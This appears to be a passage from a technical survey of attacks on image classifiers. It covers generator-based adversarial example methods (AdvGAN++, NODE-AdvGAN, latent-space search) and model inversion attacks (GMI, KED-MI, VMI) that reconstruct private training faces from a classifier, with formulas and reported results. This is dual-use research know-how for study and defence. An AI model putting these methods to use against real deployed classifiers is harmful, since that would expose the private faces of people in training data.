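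The gains against defended classifiers look larger. Under the same weak threat model, AdvGAN++ succeeded on 20.0% to 28.0% of digits for model C, 29.4% to 34.7% of pictures for the ResNet and 23.5% to 43.2% for the Wide ResNet. Mangla and colleagues swapped the labels for ensemble and iterative training when they copied AdvGAN's results for comparison. With the labels corrected, AdvGAN++ still leads in every case, but some margins change a lot. Against the iteratively trained ResNet, for example, its lead shrinks from 18 percentage points to about 3.

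These gains are hard to credit to the latent features. Xiao's team describe their experiments as targeted, and causing any error is easier than causing a chosen one. Mangla and colleagues also don't state a limit on how far each pixel could change, so their pictures may differ more from the originals than AdvGAN's did. A fair comparison would require training both generators with the same goal and limit.

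AdvGAN++ also gives up an advantage of AdvGAN. Its generator needs the latent features of every new picture, so the attacker must keep most of the classifier after training, and the attack is no longer semi-white-box in the sense Xiao's team gave the term. Mangla and colleagues say that AdvGAN++ takes less computation because the generator no longer has to encode the picture, but they report no timings, and the classifier's layers now do the encoding.

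The AdvGAN++ paper tests the attack on classifiers it was not trained against. Images made to fool the Wide ResNet also fooled the ResNet 89.4% of the time, but images made to fool the ResNet fooled the Wide ResNet only 48.2% of the time. Digit images made to fool model C fooled model B 20.2% of the time.

### NODE-AdvGAN: a perturbation in several learned steps

Xie, Wu and He (2024) designed *NODE-AdvGAN* mainly for transfer to unseen classifiers. They observed that iterative attacks change an image gradually, recomputing the gradient after each small step, whereas AdvGAN's generator produces the whole perturbation at once. Their generator works gradually, as iterative attacks do, but it learns the direction of each step during training and needs no gradients afterwards.

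The generator is a neural ordinary differential equation, a network that describes how fast something changes at each moment. If $h(t)$ is the picture at time $t$, then

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = F_\theta(h(t), t), \qquad h(0) = x,$$

where $F_\theta$ is a six-layer convolutional network and $x$ is the original picture. The altered picture is $h(T)$, the state at the end. To compute it, Xie and colleagues divide the time $T$ into $N$ equal steps and repeatedly apply

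$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\, F_\theta(h_k, t_k).$$

The experiments used $N = 5$ and $T = 0.05$, so each step adds one hundredth of the network's output to the image. More than five steps brought little improvement. The losses are the same as AdvGAN's, with both weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, set to 0.01.

Their second change is to clip the perturbation at 10/255 per pixel during training but allow 15/255 when they use the generator. They call this version NODE-AdvGAN-T. The wider limit clips less of the generator's output. Xie and colleagues suggest that the tight limit in training forces the generator to learn patterns that many classifiers respond to, though they don't test this explanation separately.

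Generators were trained against three classifiers, and their adversarial images were tested on six, all trained without a defence. In the untargeted CIFAR-10 test below, every attack used VGG16 to make its images. I-FGSM is the iterative form of FGSM, and MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step also follows the gradients of earlier steps. The numbers are success rates in per cent.

| Attack | VGG16 (used to make the pictures) | VGG19 | ResNet34 | DenseNet121 |
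|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.3 | 56.7 | 43.2 | 41.6 |
| I-FGSM | 90.5 | 68.3 | 32.8 | 27.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 81.9 | 71.4 | 57.7 | 52.0 |
| AdvGAN | 97.1 | 92.6 | 45.6 | 34.7 |
| NODE-AdvGAN | 97.5 | 93.8 | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| NODE-AdvGAN-T | 96.5 | 95.6 | 71.2 | 65.9 |

AdvGAN transfers well to VGG19, a close relative of VGG16, but falls behind MI-FGSM on the two classifiers with a different design. The new generator alone changes little, and on ResNet34 it does no better than AdvGAN. Most of the improvement comes from the tighter training limit, which is unrelated to differential equations. Xie and colleagues found that this limit also improved the original AdvGAN's transfer, but their main comparison includes AdvGAN only with the usual limit.

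They also chose the limit of 10/255 by measuring transfer from VGG16 to VGG19, ResNet18 and DenseNet169, three of the six classifiers in the final tests. An attacker with no access to the target could not tune the limit on it. However, the same value worked without new tuning on a second dataset, Fashion-MNIST, where it raised transfer by an average of 18 percentage points over NODE-AdvGAN.

Xie and colleagues measured visible change with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the average squared pixel change in decibels. A higher value means a smaller change. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16 as the target, AdvGAN's images scored 25.7 dB, NODE-AdvGAN's 27.3 dB and I-FGSM's 31.4 dB. NODE-AdvGAN therefore improved on AdvGAN, but its average squared change was still about 2.6 times that of I-FGSM. Changing every pixel by the full 15/255 allowed would give a PSNR of 24.6 dB. AdvGAN's images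 for DenseNet121 scored 24.8 dB, so its discriminator and hinge loss did little to keep the perturbation below the limit.

Generator-based attacks do not always outperform other methods, even when the attacker has the classifier's weights. Against ResNet34 on CIFAR-10, NODE-AdvGAN succeeded on 89.4% of images, while NI-FGSM, a momentum attack, succeeded on 97.5%.

### Trained generators in a common benchmark

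The gradient attacks in that comparison date from 2014 to 2020, and later ones transfer much better. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested many of them on the same 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, changing no pixel by more than 16/255. They measured success against four convolutional networks, four vision transformers (which process a picture as a set of patches) and five defences. The attacks normally had access only to ResNet-50.

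The benchmark does not include AdvGAN. The closest method it includes is GE-AdvGAN, which updates the generator's weights using gradients from several frequency-altered versions of each picture. GE-AdvGAN fooled the 13 classifiers and defences 52.2% of the time on average. LTP, the best of the trained generators, averaged 75.1%. It trains its generator to change the features inside a classifier as much as possible, without aiming at the label directly.

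Among attacks that compute gradients for each picture, FGSM averaged 30.3%, I-FGSM 27.7% and MI-FGSM 38.3%. GE-AdvGAN beats all three, but the best attack in the same group, MEF, which looks for perturbations that keep working when the picture changes slightly, reached 77.5%. OPS, which combines gradients from many transformed and randomly disturbed versions of a picture, averaged 91.2%. Beating only the older gradient attacks, as NODE-AdvGAN-T does, therefore doesn't show that a generator transfers better than per-picture attacks in general.

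Wang and colleagues warn against ranking attacks from different categories in this way, because attackers can combine methods. The averages also hide large differences between classifiers. GE-AdvGAN fooled VGG-16 on 90.1% of pictures, but the vision transformers ViT and PiT on only 18.1% and 12.1%.

The adversarially trained classifier mislabelled 41.2% of GE-AdvGAN's pictures and 41.1% of LTP's, but many of these errors probably did not result from the attacks. It also mislabelled 39.7% of the pictures from I-FGSM, an attack that fooled the undefended ViT only 7.5% of the time. The benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, so the likeliest explanation is that this classifier also gets many unaltered pictures wrong. Three generators trained for targeted attacks got their chosen label from it on only 0.1% to 0.2% of pictures. Targeted attacks are harder in any case, but ordinary mistakes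 can hardly inflate this figure because they rarely produce the chosen label.

### Searching a ready-made latent space

An attacker can also use a generative model without training one. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Its encoder compresses a picture into a latent code, and its decoder turns the code back into a picture. The attack starts from the code of the original picture and changes it in 150 small steps, each of which raises the loss of a classifier the attacker has. At each step, the attack runs the classifier on four randomly resized and cropped versions of the picture, so that the result doesn't depend on one picture size. A penalty discourages pixel changes above 16/255.

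The decoder tends to turn small changes in the code into smooth changes across the picture, and Shaar and colleagues argue that different classifiers respond to these in similar ways. With ResNet-50 as the attacker's classifier, the attack fooled nine classifiers, including ResNet-50, 89.9% of the time on average, compared with 83.4% for the best of seven rival attacks. The lead was larger on ViT, where the attack succeeded 71.3% of the time and the best rival 49.5%. Averaged over five defences, the attack succeeded 70.8% of the time and the best rival 47.9%. The rivals did not include OPS or MEF.

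The penalty also let at least some of these pictures exceed the limit of 16/255 per pixel. If every picture had stayed within it, the PSNR could not have fallen below 24.05 dB, but the average was 22.26 dB. Exceeding the limit gives the attack an advantage over rivals that stay within it. In a study with eight participants, people judged the altered pictures to be originals 19% of the time, compared with 91.5% for unaltered pictures.

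### When training a generator pays off

Once trained, a generator is still by far the fastest attack. Xie and colleagues measured 0.12 seconds for AdvGAN to alter 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 1.08 seconds for NODE-AdvGAN and 17.1 seconds for I-FGSM. But training went through 50,000 pictures 150 times, which takes 7.5 million gradient computations through the classifier. I-FGSM needs ten per picture, so it could attack 750,000 pictures with the same number. The search in Stable Diffusion's latent space needs 600 per picture, so it could attack only 12,500. Training a generator therefore saves computation after far fewer pictures when the alternative is that search rather than I-FGSM. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues, 2026) uses the same train-once approach to attack networks that detect AI-generated pictures.

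A trained generator saves computation only while it works against its target. If the owner retrains the classifier with a defence, an attacker who has the new weights can train another generator, but must repeat the full training. An attacker without the new weights has to rely on transfer, which depends heavily on how the generator was trained. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the success rates of five trained generators on ViT ranged from 18% to 56%.

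## Generative model inversion (GMI): searching a GAN's images for a private class

GMI's generator makes new pictures, whereas AdvGAN's alters pictures that the attacker already has. Zhang and colleagues introduced GMI because the existing way of inverting a face classifier, which used no generator, failed on deep networks. Fang and colleagues credit GMI as the first attack to recover colour pictures from deeper convolutional networks, and many later attacks keep its structure.

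### Searching pixel by pixel

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) presented the older method in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. They trained face classifiers on 40 people, with seven grey-scale photographs of each. Their search starts from an image with every pixel set to zero. It computes the gradient of the chosen person's score at each of about 10,300 pixels, takes a small step that raises the score, and repeats this up to 5,000 times, stopping early if 100 steps bring no improvement.

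Fredrikson and colleagues tested their reconstructions by showing each one to Mechanical Turk workers next to five real faces. The workers picked the matching face or said the person was not there, so guessing would be right about one time in six. For the simplest classifier, a softmax regression with no hidden layers, workers were right in 75% of all trials. When the person was among the five faces, they picked the right one up to 87% of the time.

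The attack worked less well on two classifiers with hidden layers. It recovered only a faint outline of the face from the classifier with one hidden layer, and a blur from the one with two. Poor recognition was not the cause, because these classifiers had error rates of 4.2% and 3.3%, compared with 7.5% for the softmax regression.

The mathematics of softmax regression suggests a reason. Each person's logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the gradient of the log score for person $c$ is

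$$\nabla_x \log p_c = w_c - \sum_k p_k w_k ,$$

where $w_k$ is the list of pixel weights for person $k$. Laid out as a picture, these weights form a rough template of that person. Every step adds the template of person $c$ and subtracts a weighted average of all 40 templates, so the result is bound to look something like a face. In a network with hidden layers, the gradient also depends on how strongly each hidden unit responds to the current picture, and there is no fixed template to add.

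For the network with two hidden layers, Fredrikson's team also denoised and sharpened the picture after every step. This served as a simple image prior, since photographs are mostly smooth with clear edges. It made the reconstructions more recognisable but contained no information about faces.

On the deep classifiers that Zhang and colleagues attacked, the same search produced only meaningless patterns that the classifiers classified as the target people. The depth of the networks is a more likely cause of this failure than the size of the images, which had 12,288 values, not many more than the 10,300 in the earlier experiments.

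*Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017) had warned of this outcome. It cites an experiment in which following a network's gradient from a random picture produced another random-looking picture, which the network classified as an aeroplane. Large parts of the input space contain no real pictures, but a network still assigns labels there, often with high confidence, so an attacker could mistake an image from such a region for private information. The paper also used a GAN to avoid this problem, but its attacker takes part in training the classifier and can influence it, whereas GMI attacks a classifier that has already been trained.

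### First stage: training the GAN on public faces

GMI's attacker first collects photographs of other people, for example by crawling the web. They need no labels. The attacker uses them to train a Wasserstein GAN, whose objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[D(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_z\left[D(G(z))\right].$$

Here the discriminator outputs a score that can be any real number, whereas an ordinary GAN's discriminator outputs a probability. Training the discriminator widens the gap between the average scores of real and generated faces, and training the generator narrows it. The theory requires the score to change only gradually as the image changes, because otherwise the discriminator could widen the gap without limit. The advantage is that the generator still gets a useful gradient when the discriminator can easily recognise its images.

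A GAN trained this way can still be of little use for inversion. Suppose that all its faces produce nearly the same values inside the target classifier. The attacker then can't tell which of them comes closest to employee 17. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a diversity term, which the generator is trained to increase:

$$L_{\text{div}}(G) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2}\left[\frac{\|F(G(z_1)) - F(G(z_2))\|}{\|z_1 - z_2\|}\right].$$

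$F$ is the target classifier's feature extractor, the layers that turn an image into features before the final classification. If two latent vectors are 10 apart and the features of the faces generated from them are 5 apart, the ratio is 0.5, and it falls to 0 if both faces have the same features. Two faces that differ only in ways the target classifier ignores, such as the colour of the background, therefore add almost nothing to the term. The term has a weight of 0.5 in the full objective, and the discriminator keeps the generator from increasing it with images that no longer look like faces.

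The diversity term uses $F$, which belongs to one particular classifier, so the attacker needs the target's weights already in the first stage and must train a new GAN for every target. Zhang's team left the term out when they compared many classifiers, so that all of them could share one GAN. They don't report how much the term adds to attack accuracy.

### Second stage: searching for the latent vector

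With both GAN networks now fixed, the attacker looks for the latent vector that minimises

$$L(z) = -D(G(z)) - 100 \log C(G(z)),$$

where $C$ is the target classifier's score for the attacked person. The first part is the prior loss, which is low for faces that the discriminator rates as realistic. The second is the identity loss with a weight of 100.

A face with a good discriminator score of 2 but a target classifier score of only 0.01 for employee 17 has a loss of −2 + 460.5 = 458.5. A less realistic face, with a discriminator score of −1 but a classifier score of 0.9 for employee 17, has a loss of 1 + 10.5 = 11.5. The search will move from the first face to the second if it can reach the second.

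The balance changes as the target classifier's confidence $C$ rises. Raising $C$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss by about 59, which outweighs any ordinary drop in realism. Raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 lowers the loss by only 1, so a small change in the discriminator's score can matter as much. For most of the search, the pictures remain faces mainly because the generator can make little else. The prior loss is more of a safeguard against unusual latent vectors, from which even a good generator may produce a distorted face.

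Zhang and colleagues drew the starting vector at random from a normal distribution and took 1,500 steps. Such a search can end at a face that no small change improves, even though a quite different face would score higher. They therefore ran it from five random starts, for a total of 7,500 steps per person, and kept the result with the lowest identity loss. This final choice doesn't use the discriminator, so a slightly odd face is selected if the target classifier gives it the highest probability of being that person.

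### What the generator does to the gradient

Both the pixel search and GMI begin with the same gradient at the pixels. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, examined what happens to this gradient on its way back through the generator. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_z L = J^{\top} \nabla_x L ,$$

where $J$ is a table of how much each pixel value changes when each latent number changes. A small step of size $\eta$ against this gradient changes the picture by approximately

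$$-\eta\, J J^{\top} \nabla_x L .$$

The picture can therefore change only by combinations of the changes that the individual latent numbers produce. Suppose the pixel gradient contains two changes, a fine speckle on the cheek and a wider jaw. If no latent number produces speckle, multiplying by $J^{\top}$ removes the speckle. The wider jaw remains because the generator can produce it. The pixel search would add both, and because many kinds of speckle can raise the score, speckle would soon cover the picture.

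Peng and colleagues measured how much of the gradient lies in directions in which the generator can change its image. Their alignment score is the length of that part divided by the length of the whole gradient. A random pattern would score about $\sqrt{k/d}$ for $k$ latent numbers and $d$ pixel values. With the 100 latent numbers and 12,288 pixel values of the face example, this would be about 0.09, so that part would hold less than 1% of the squared length. The gradients of classifiers trained in the ordinary way scored only slightly higher than random patterns, which means that the generator discards nearly all of the gradient that a search over pixels would follow.

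Peng's team made these measurements on later attacks, including Plug-and-Play, but GMI's gradient passes through its generator in the same way. The filtering explains why the search ends at a face. It doesn't guarantee that the face belongs to the right person, because the target classifier can give high scores to two different faces.

### Results on 1,000 people

Zhang and colleagues cropped the CelebA pictures to remove most of the background and shrank them to 64 by 64 pixels. They trained the target classifiers on 90% of the private pictures and kept the rest for testing. One version of the paper gives 21,152 private pictures instead of 30,000, but the same attack results.

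The attack was tested on three targets. VGG16 and ResNet-152 are general image classifiers with 16 and 152 layers, adapted to output 1,000 identities, and face.evoLVe was designed for face recognition. The table gives attack accuracy and top-5 attack accuracy as percentages.

| Target classifier | Pixel search | GAN without the target classifier | GMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 28 / 53 |
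| ResNet-152 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 44 / 72 |
| face.evoLVe | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 46 / 76 |

Random guessing among 1,000 people would be right 0.1% of the time, or 0.5% with five guesses. GMI was far more accurate, using only the classifier and photographs of other people. It was more accurate against the more advanced networks, which Zhang's team attributes to those networks' better predictions.

The evaluation classifier has the same architecture as face.evoLVe but was also trained on a large additional set of faces. The shared architecture could make it more likely to make the same mistakes as that target. The effect on the main result is probably small, since the attack did almost as well against ResNet-152, which has a different architecture.

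GMI looks less successful when measured by nearest-neighbour feature distance. Its faces were 11% to 19% closer to a training photograph of the right person than faces the GAN produced without the target classifier. The meaningless patterns from the pixel search were almost exactly as far away as those realistic but unrelated faces, at around 2,400. Because the measure barely separates the two, it is weak evidence of likeness, and Zhang's team give no distance between two real photographs of the same person for comparison.

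They also tested whether the reconstructions had the right general attributes, using classifiers trained to detect each one:

| Attribute | Pixel search | GAN without the target classifier | GMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 55 | 64 | 78 |
| Bushy eyebrows | 65 | 65 | 76 |
| Glasses | 63 | 78 | 90 |
| Male | 47 | 51 | 74 |
| Moustache | 74 | 70 | 88 |
| Young | 51 | 61 | 70 |

GMI beat the GAN used without the target classifier on all six, by 9 to 23 percentage points. Even so, about a quarter of its faces had the wrong sex according to the attribute classifier. This is a serious fault in a portrait, though some of these cases may be the attribute classifier's errors.

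The 90% accuracy for glasses is less impressive than it looks, because the GAN without the target classifier was already right 78% of the time. Zhang's team say they chose attributes that about half the people have, so a method with no information about the person should be right about half the time. The higher figure suggests that most people in the test had no glasses and that most generated faces had none either.

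### The inpainting control

The middle column in both tables is a control that Zhang and colleagues call pure image inpainting. Inpainting means filling in missing parts of a picture so that the result looks natural. The control uses the same GAN design as GMI and also produces realistic faces, but it doesn't use the target classifier, so its figures are identical for all three targets.

The control's 0% rules out the possibility that the evaluation classifier scores any sharp, realistic face higher than the pixel search's noise. The advantage must therefore come from the target classifier's gradient, although this alone doesn't prove that a person would recognise the face.

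The control is easy to beat when the attacker has no photograph of the person, because a random face will almost never match the right person out of 1,000. It is a much stricter test when the attacker has a damaged photograph, since the photograph alone may identify the person.

### Starting from a blurred or masked photograph

People often blur or cover faces in published pictures to keep the subjects anonymous. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker such a picture from the private data, along with its class label. The attacker's aim is to restore the hidden face.

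The generator now takes two inputs, the damaged photograph and the latent vector. A separate set of layers processes each input, and a third set combines their outputs into a complete picture. For masked photographs, the GAN also has a second discriminator, which receives only a small patch containing the edge of the mask. It penalises visible seams, while the first discriminator evaluates the whole picture. The search for the latent vector works as before. The pixel search starts from the damaged photograph.

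The attack accuracies, in per cent, cover the same three target classifiers:

| Damage | Pixel search | Inpainting control | GMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0 to 1 | 6 | 43 to 51 |
| Mask over the centre of the face | 9 to 14 | 34 | 78 to 82 |
| T-shaped mask over the face | 11 | 20 | 58 to 64 |

GMI's highest attack accuracy on faces is 82%, but much of that comes from the masked photograph. With the same mask, a control that did not use the target classifier reached 34%, so the classifier accounts for the remaining 44 to 48 percentage points. The mask over the centre hides the eyes and nose but may leave the mouth visible.

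Zhang's team designed the T-shaped mask to hide every identifying feature of the face. The control still reached 20% with a masked photograph, compared with 0% with no photograph. The evaluation classifier must therefore have recognised some people from what the mask left visible, perhaps their hair or the outline of their head.

Having a blurred photograph, rather than none, helped the attacker surprisingly little. It raised GMI's attack accuracy by 15 percentage points against VGG16 but by only 5 or 6 against the other two classifiers.

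In these tests, the restored pictures can also be compared directly with the undamaged photograph, without an evaluation classifier. With the mask over the centre, GMI's pictures had a PSNR of 27.3 to 27.7 dB and the control's had 25.5 dB, so GMI's average squared pixel error was 35% to 40% lower. A smoother picture can also have a higher PSNR, so this doesn't prove that the restored face is a better likeness. But it shows that the target classifier led the search towards the photograph, and not only towards patterns that another classifier accepts.

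### Fewer public faces, and faces from elsewhere

The attacker doesn't need many public photographs. When Zhang and colleagues cut the number of people in the public data from 1,000 to 100, attack accuracy fell by only 6 or 7 percentage points, for example from 78% to 72% against VGG16.

Distribution shift reduced attack accuracy more, from between 77% and 81% to between 48% and 56%. In this test, the GAN was trained on PubFig83, which has 13,600 pictures of 83 people, and the target classifiers were trained on CelebA. More of the people in PubFig83 wear sunglasses, which makes it harder for the GAN to learn what the area around the eyes looks like.

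They then rotated the PubFig83 pictures to level the eyes and cropped them to the face. Attack accuracy rose to between 66% and 70%. Much of the loss in accuracy therefore came from the tilt and framing of the faces, which an attacker can correct with ordinary software.

These figures are much higher than the 28% to 46% in the main test, which used public faces from CelebA itself. This is probably because the attacker again had photographs with the centre masked. The paper doesn't say that the attacker had these photographs, but its figures for the pixel search (14%, 9% and 12%) are the same as in the centre-mask test. If the attacker did have them, part of the success came from the visible part of the photograph, as in that test. The paper gives no control figure for a GAN trained on PubFig83, and no result for an attacker who has only PubFig83 and the classifier.

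Small differences in this test may also be due to chance. Against face.evoLVe, the attack using public images of 1,000 people reached 77% here and 82% in the centre-mask test, under what appear to be the same conditions.

### Digits and chest X-rays

Zhang and colleagues set a harder task with MNIST, where the target classifier was trained only on the digits 5 to 9 and the public data contained only 0 to 4. Public face images at least include the eyes, noses and mouths that a GAN needs to produce a private face, but these public digits did not include the shapes to be recovered. To give the GAN more variety, they trained another network to produce shapes in between the public digits and added these to the public data. GMI reached an attack accuracy of 80%, compared with 40% for the pixel search and 20% for guessing.

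For the other test, they trained an 18-layer ResNet on 10,000 chest X-rays in seven disease classes and the GAN on 10,000 X-rays from other classes. GMI reached 71%. The pixel search reached 14%, the same as guessing among seven classes.

The paper doesn't state how many reconstructions these percentages are based on, but they are consistent with one per class. In that case, 40% and 80% would be two and four of the five digits, and 14% and 71% would be one and five of the seven diseases. If so, the two tests together judged only 12 pictures from each attack.

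In the face experiments, each class is one person, so any picture that shows what the class looks like exposes that person. A class of X-rays comes from many patients, so a successful reconstruction can show the typical signs of a disease without resembling any one patient's X-ray. It then reveals what the classifier has learned about the disease, which may already be in a medical textbook.

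## KED-MI: fitting the GAN to the target classifier

In its own tests, GMI produced a face that the evaluation classifier accepted for fewer than half of the 1,000 people attacked. Chen and colleagues asked whether deep classifiers retain little about their training pictures or whether GMI failed to extract what they retain. They concluded that the problem was GMI and designed KED-MI (knowledge-enriched distributional model inversion). KED-MI keeps GMI's two stages, but uses the target classifier to help train the GAN in the first. In the second, the attacker searches for a region of latent space instead of a single point.

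### Training the GAN on the classifier's labels

Training a generator only to make realistic faces does not teach it which features distinguish one employee from another. GMI's diversity term uses the target classifier only to make the generated faces differ from each other. In KED-MI, the attacker also runs every public photograph through the target classifier and records its scores. The people in these photographs are not employees, but the classifier must still divide its scores among the 1,000 employees. One stranger might get 0.6 for employee 17 and 0.2 for employee 402. This list of scores, called a soft label, shows which employees the stranger resembles in the features that the classifier uses.

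For $K$ private classes, the discriminator has $K+1$ outputs, so 1,001 in the face example. The first 1,000 must predict the soft label, and the last gives the probability that the picture is fake. Let $C_k(x)$ be the target classifier's score for person $k$, $d_k(x)$ the discriminator's output for the same person, and $D(x) = 1 - d_{K+1}(x)$ its probability that the picture is real. The discriminator minimises

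$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k(x)\log d_k(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log D(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_z\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right].$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between the target classifier's soft labels and the discriminator's predictions on public photographs, and the other two are the usual GAN loss. To predict the soft labels, the discriminator must learn the facial features that the target classifier relies on.

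The generator learns from these features through a different loss:

$$L_G = \left\|\mathbb{E}_x\left[f(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_z\left[f(G(z))\right]\right\|_2^2 + \lambda_h L_{\text{entropy}}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of values at an intermediate layer of the discriminator. The first term, called feature matching, makes the average features of generated faces match those of public photographs. The second is the entropy of the target classifier's scores for generated faces, with a weight $\lambda_h$ of 0.0001. Entropy is lower when one score dominates. It is 0.83 for scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and 0.11 for scores of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. A classifier is usually confident about its own training pictures, so Chen and colleagues reasoned that faces with confident scores are more likely to resemble those pictures.

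### A region of latent space instead of a point

A company's classifier learns employee 17 from many photographs, with different poses and expressions. GMI looks for one latent vector to represent them all. KED-MI instead learns a normal distribution for each person, with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and draws latent vectors from it:

$$z = \sigma\epsilon + \mu, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

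Writing the draw this way keeps the randomness in $\epsilon$, so the gradient can pass through $z$ to $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Suppose one latent number has $\mu = 0.4$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, and the random draw is 1.5. Then $z$ is 0.7. Raising $\mu$ by 0.1 would raise $z$ by 0.1, and raising $\sigma$ by 0.1 would raise it by 0.15. The attacker starts with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ and takes 1,500 steps to minimise

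$$L = -\mathbb{E}_z\left[\log D(G(z))\right] + 100\, L_{\text{id}} .$$

The KED-MI paper prints the identity loss in two versions that are not equivalent. The general definition has no logarithm,

$$L_{\text{id}} = -\mathbb{E}_z\left[C_k(G(z))\right],$$

but the formula for computing it from $n$ random draws does:

$$L_{\text{id}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n} \log C_k\left(G(\sigma\epsilon_l + \mu)\right).$$

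The difference matters most at the start of the search. The gradient of a score equals the score times the gradient of its logarithm. If a random face scores 0.001 for employee 17, the gradient is 1,000 times weaker without the logarithm, and the search would barely move. The experiments probably used the logarithm. *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023), which used KED-MI's released code, gives the negative log-likelihood as KED-MI's identity loss.

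### Results on CelebA

Chen and colleagues attacked the same three kinds of face classifier as Zhang and colleagues did, again trained on images of 1,000 people from CelebA. The table gives attack accuracy and top-5 attack accuracy in per cent.

| Target classifier | GMI | KED-MI |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 21 / 43 | 72 / 92 |
| ResNet-152 | 32 / 57 | 81 / 96 |
| face.evoLVe | 31 / 53 | 81 / 96 |

The distance to the nearest training photograph also fell, by 20% to 22%. Among the attributes tested, lipstick improved most, from 57% to 74% correct, and sex rose from 86% to 94%. Glasses, blond hair and bushy eyebrows changed by at most one percentage point, since GMI already got them right 84% to 95% of the time.

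GMI's scores here are well below the 28%, 44% and 46% in its own paper, probably because the two papers scored it differently. Zhang and colleagues kept whichever of five attempts had the lowest identity loss, whereas Chen and colleagues averaged the accuracy of all five. With the same averaging, Nguyen and colleagues got similarly low figures for GMI (19%, 31% and 27%). They scored KED-MI on the average of five random draws too, so the comparison between the attacks is fair. But a real attacker would keep the best face, so the averages may understate what either attack can achieve.

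To find out which change mattered most, Chen and colleagues attacked VGG16 with different parts of KED-MI:

| Version | Attack accuracy (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| GMI | 21 | 52.5 |
| Soft labels | 35 | 33.8 |
| Soft labels and entropy term | 43 | 31.1 |
| Learned distribution only | 47 | 45.3 |
| Soft labels and learned distribution | 62 | 23.8 |
| All three | 72 | 23.7 |

The learned distribution alone adds 26 percentage points, more than the two changes to the GAN's training combined, and it works even with a GAN trained without information from the target classifier. A search for a single latent vector can stop at an isolated one that scores highly because of a quirk in the classifier. A distribution with some spread gets a low loss only if most of the faces around its mean score well, so an isolated high-scoring vector does little to lower its loss. The soft labels improve realism more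 than the distribution does, reducing FID from 52.5 to 33.8, while the distribution alone reduces it to 45.3. FID in this test covers only the faces that the evaluation classifier recognised.

### A 6 in place of a 0

KED-MI's advantage was larger on MNIST. The target classifier had trained on the digits 0 to 4, and the public data contained only 5 to 9. GMI's attack accuracy was 8%, and KED-MI's was 68%.

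When GMI attacked the class 0, it tended to generate a 6. The target classifier had only five labels and had not been trained on any 6s, so it labelled the image as a 0 with high confidence, which already met the search's objective. The evaluation classifier, trained on all ten digits, classified the image as a 6. KED-MI generated a 0 using the same public digits. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the GAN's training, which retains the features of public digits that are likely to occur in private ones.

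Zhang and colleagues reported 80% attack accuracy for GMI on MNIST, but they attacked the digits 5 to 9 and added artificial in-between shapes to the public data. KED-MI raised attack accuracy from 56% to 96% on CIFAR-10 and from 21% to 47% on chest X-rays.

### Unsuitable public faces and additional classifiers

KED-MI depends heavily on suitable public photographs. Against VGG16, its accuracy fell from 72% with public faces from CelebA to 36% with FFHQ and 13% with FaceScrub. GMI's accuracy on the same datasets fell from 21% to 15% and 3%. Chen and colleagues suggest that FaceScrub gave worse results because its images have low resolution, poor lighting and sometimes only part of a face. Resolution is probably not the main cause, because they reduced the images in every dataset to 64 by 64 pixels.

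By contrast, attacking several classifiers at once raised attack accuracy. If an attacker has three networks trained on the same private photographs, KED-MI can average their soft-label losses when training the discriminator and their identity losses during the search. Accuracy reached between 90% and 92% with two classifiers and 95% with all three. GMI also improved, to 67% with three. A face that exploits a quirk of one network is unlikely to get a high score from two others. The architecture shared by face.evoLVe and the evaluation classifier can't explain the improvement, since VGG16 and ResNet-152 together gave 92%.

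### VMI: rewarding variety

If KED-MI's search reached its optimum, the learned distribution's $\sigma$ would shrink to zero and leave a single point, as in GMI. This is because the average loss over a region can't be lower than the loss at the region's best point, and nothing in KED-MI's objective rewards a larger spread. In *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022) pointed out this theoretical flaw and proposed an objective that prevents it.

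Their attack, VMI, treats inversion as a problem of statistical inference. The aim is a distribution $q$ over latent vectors whose images match the distribution of the attacked person's photographs. The mismatch between two distributions can be measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ. Bayes' rule splits this mismatch into a part that depends on the classifier and a part that depends on what faces look like in general. After replacing quantities that the attacker can't know with ones they can compute, Wang and colleagues arrive at

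$$L_{\text{VMI}}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[-\log C_k(G(z))\right] + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\right).$$

The first term is the familiar identity loss. The second keeps $q$ close to the standard normal distribution from which the GAN drew its latent vectors in training. If $q$ is itself normal, the divergence for each latent number is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2 + \mu^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

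With $\mu = 0$, this is 0 for a spread of 1, 1.8 for a spread of 0.1 and 4.1 for a spread of 0.01. It grows without limit as the spread approaches zero, so the distribution can't collapse to a point.

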